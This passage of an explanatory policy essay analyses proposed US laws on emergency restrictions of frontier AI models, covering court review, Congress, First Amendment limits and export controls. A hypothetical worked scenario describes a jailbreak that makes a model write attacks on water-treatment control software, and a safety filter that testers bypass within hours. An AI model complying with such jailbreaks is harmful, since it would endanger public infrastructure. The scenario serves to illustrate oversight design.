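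A law could let agencies use test data only to prevent the catastrophic harms that justify the tests. In a comparable arrangement, NASA has since 1976 collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and removed their names before passing the reports to the aviation regulator. Pilots can be more candid with NASA because it cannot punish them.

Limits on sharing can also be dangerous. The 9/11 Commission found that barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators had kept them from sharing information about some of the hijackers. If testers discover a flaw in hospital software, its maker and the cybersecurity agency need to know at once. The law should therefore allow such warnings and require a record of each one that an auditor could check.

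### Emergency orders and written reasons

If officials can only ban a model or do nothing, they may ban it when a warning would have been enough. Graduated remedies give them other choices, such as a private notice to the developer, a public warning, a limit on certain uses and, finally, a suspension. Stronger remedies would require stronger evidence, but in an emergency officials need to be able to skip the milder ones.

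The FRONTIER Act, in the version that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets out such a power in detail. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to only some users or uses, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard. The process would have two stages:

- **A provisional order** would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.
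- **A final order** would last up to 90 days. It would require a written finding that explained the evidence. The Secretary could renew the order any number of times, but would need a new finding each time.

Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. This would be a large improvement on the first June letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the danger. The developer could also ask for a hearing, where it would see all the information the Secretary had relied on. Writing reasons takes time. It could also reveal how an attack works, so the published version could leave out sensitive details.

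The bill has gaps, however. The Secretary could choose the officer who runs the hearing. The Secretary would also have to apply the department's published test methods before making a final finding, but only if the department had published any, which gives officials a reason not to publish them.

### Courts that can see secret evidence

Federal judges can read classified evidence by virtue of their office, without a security clearance. Finding someone to argue the company's side is harder. The special court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents usually hears only from the government. Its judges approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

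A court that reviews orders against AI models should hear from a lawyer who represents the developer and has a security clearance. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have seen classified evidence on similar terms. Clearances take time, though, and the lawyer may be unable to show the evidence to the engineers who understand it best. But without such a lawyer, a developer would have roughly the right that the wind-farm company Ralls won against CFIUS, which was to see and answer only the unclassified evidence.

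Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an identical order under this bill could also have ended before a judge considered it.

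Judges could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and they would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit being filed. A better law would let developers sue over a provisional order on the same timetable. A judge with little technical knowledge might lift a justified order, but the law could reduce that risk by keeping orders in force until the judge had heard both sides.

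### Inspectors general, Congress and expiry dates

The Carter Page report shows that an inspector general can find mistakes that judges miss. An inspector with access to the test records could look for both unjustified restrictions and dangerous models that testers had cleared. But inspectors' reports usually come long after the decision, and the President can remove the inspector. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

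Congress could act sooner if it knew about an order. The July FRONTIER bill would give the relevant committees a copy within three days and a report on all such orders twice a year. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further, by requiring disclosure, court access and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, regardless of which law officials used.

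A congressional override would be weaker than it sounds, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to overturn his vetoes.

Congress would have more control if orders ended after, say, 90 days unless it voted to extend them. But legislators might let an order lapse while the model was still dangerous.

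The testing body itself could also have an expiry date, like the seven-year limit in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. This would force supporters to defend its record, although staff and developers would face uncertainty as the date approached. Congress let the Patriot Act's expanded power to obtain business records for security investigations expire in March 2020. But expiry dates did little to limit export controls, because presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. A testing law should therefore forbid the President from using emergency powers to continue the programme.

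### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Status | Who would test | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Revised by Democrat Lori Trahan; the July version went to House committees | Private assessors with a government licence | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) |
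| MONITOR | Introduced in the Senate by Democrat Adam Schiff on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Any covered model without approval for release |
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Unacceptably dangerous models; AI research that outruns set limits |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the science committee is also considering it. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised version. Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

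The July version of FRONTIER has the clearest limit on harms, because its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's closed list. But private assessors would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill does not define "benefits", so an assessor might count a model's commercial value or its usefulness in competing with China, neither of which bears on how dangerous the model is.

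The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that it relies on outside specialists and has the Commerce Department step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. That would limit the department's routine power over releases. However, the July version creates the post of under secretary for AI security in a single definition, and none of its nine sections is devoted to setting up or funding an office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission. An understaffed office might miss dangers or rely too heavily on the assessors it is supposed to supervise.

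MONITOR would change the trigger for review the most, because it would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A formal system could give companies clearer rules and make refusals easier to challenge, but unless the law set a deadline, the government could block a release by not making a decision. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supported placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Monitors who worked there every day would see more than occasional visitors do, but they might become reluctant to criticise the company.

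SAFE AI would give the government the widest powers, letting CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. These powers would address recursive self-improvement, but the testing centre would then both write rules and judge compliance with them. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the same concentration of authority at the NSA.

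*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises a bill with due process, civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power for serious and immediate danger. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The checks on emergency orders therefore need to start just as early.

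The Center for American Progress cites the AI Kill Switch Act alongside FRONTIER, but Hashim and colleagues do not count the Act among the three bills they consider serious. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### First Amendment limits on approval rules

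A rule that requires approval before release could be a prior restraint on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required safeguards for such rules. A censor must decide quickly. The censor must also go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the law does not protect it. In Daniel Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit faulted the encryption licensing rules for lacking similar safeguards, though it later withdrew that opinion.

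It is uncertain whether courts would apply this test to an AI model. People use models to write and learn, but a model's weights are numbers that nobody can read as an argument. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A rule about whether a model can break into a power station also looks more like product safety than censorship. The constitutional objection would be much stronger if officials withheld approval because of a model's political answers.

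A severe danger might justify even restraining speech. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

Bills that only require testing are easier to defend than MONITOR's approval rule, since they would still let a developer release its model. If Congress requires approval, a short deadline and a quick court hearing would limit scope creep and make the law more likely to survive a challenge.

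Officials could also threaten a company in private instead of issuing a formal rule. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If officials pressed a developer to change its model's political answers, this ruling could help the developer, but only if it was willing to sue.

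### A worked emergency

Suppose Congress combines the best of these checks in one law. Outside assessors test models, a senior Commerce official who does not run the tests decides what to do, and a developer can go to court immediately. An emergency order expires after 14 days unless officials present new evidence and a judge allows an extension. Suppose also that a company releases a closed model on day 0.

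- **Day 3:** An assessor finds a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on the software that controls water-treatment plants. The assessor tells the developer, the testing body and the software's maker that day.
- **Day 4:** The testing body gives the new model and its closest rivals the same 40 tasks. The new model succeeds at 18, while no rival succeeds at more than 3. An attack could poison the water supply of a city, so the finding meets the definition of catastrophic risk.
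- **Day 5:** The developer adds a filter, but testers get around it within hours. The Commerce official orders the company to stop most customers from using the model on industrial control software. Water companies and their security contractors can continue, and nobody's nationality matters. The developer and Congress receive written reasons.
- **Day 6:** The developer sues. Its cleared lawyer sees classified evidence that a foreign group has been probing the same software.
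- **Day 9:** A judge upholds the limit on customers but strikes out a clause that would have stopped the company from training its next model, because the evidence does not concern training.
- **Day 13:** The company submits a better safeguard, and testing begins again.
- **Day 15:** The model now succeeds at 2 of the 40 tasks, no more than its rivals. This meets the condition in the order, so the official has to lift it.
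- **Day 45:** The software's maker has fixed the flaws. The testing body publishes its results and the reasons for the order, without the attack code.

If the safeguard had failed, the order would still have ended on day 19 unless a judge extended it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order from day 5 could have lasted until day 50 without an ordinary court challenge.

The design does not remove the danger. Customers could use the jailbreak for five days, and any attack they saved would still work until the water companies updated their software. If the company had published the model's weights, the order could not have recalled the copies, and testing before release would be the only part of this system that could help much.

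The quick schedule also works only if 40 tasks give a clear answer. If the new model had succeeded at 6 and a rival at 3, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The official would then have had to choose between a public warning and a restriction on weak evidence. A judge could check whether the official had explained that choice, but probably could not tell which option was safer.

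### What would stop officials from using export controls instead?

Very little would currently keep a testing body within its limits, because the June 2026 order left export controls intact and ECRA exempts them from most ordinary court review. An official who wanted to avoid a new testing law's deadlines could send another letter like the one that shut down Fable 5.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the government, including the President, could restrict a developer's model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another law for this unless that law expressly mentioned the emergency power. A developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to block any order that broke this rule.

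This clause could have stopped the June order if a court had found that officials were acting on fear of an imminent catastrophe. But the officials could have claimed instead that the model would help a foreign military in the long run, or that it posed a danger too small to count as catastrophic. The clause covers restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a judge could look behind a false explanation, but that would take time and evidence.

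The bill also gives only the developer the right to sue, and the developer might need the Commerce Department's goodwill for its next model. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over Fable 5, could not have used this provision. Extending it to customers who lose access would produce more lawsuits, some of them frivolous, but enforcing the limit would depend less on one company's willingness to sue.

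The Center for American Progress's approach covers more cases because its safeguards would apply to any restriction on a model, whatever law authorized it. Congress could combine this with a narrow amendment to ECRA under which giving customers access to a model on an American server would not in itself count as an export, though sending the model's weights to a foreign laboratory still would. If Congress later wanted to control remote access by particular foreign militaries, it could create that power separately, with its own deadline and court review.

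None of this would prevent an informal request like the one that delayed the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since a company can always agree to wait. Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing and report them to its committees within a few days. Some officials would still make them by telephone, but that would violate the rule, and an inspector general could investigate.
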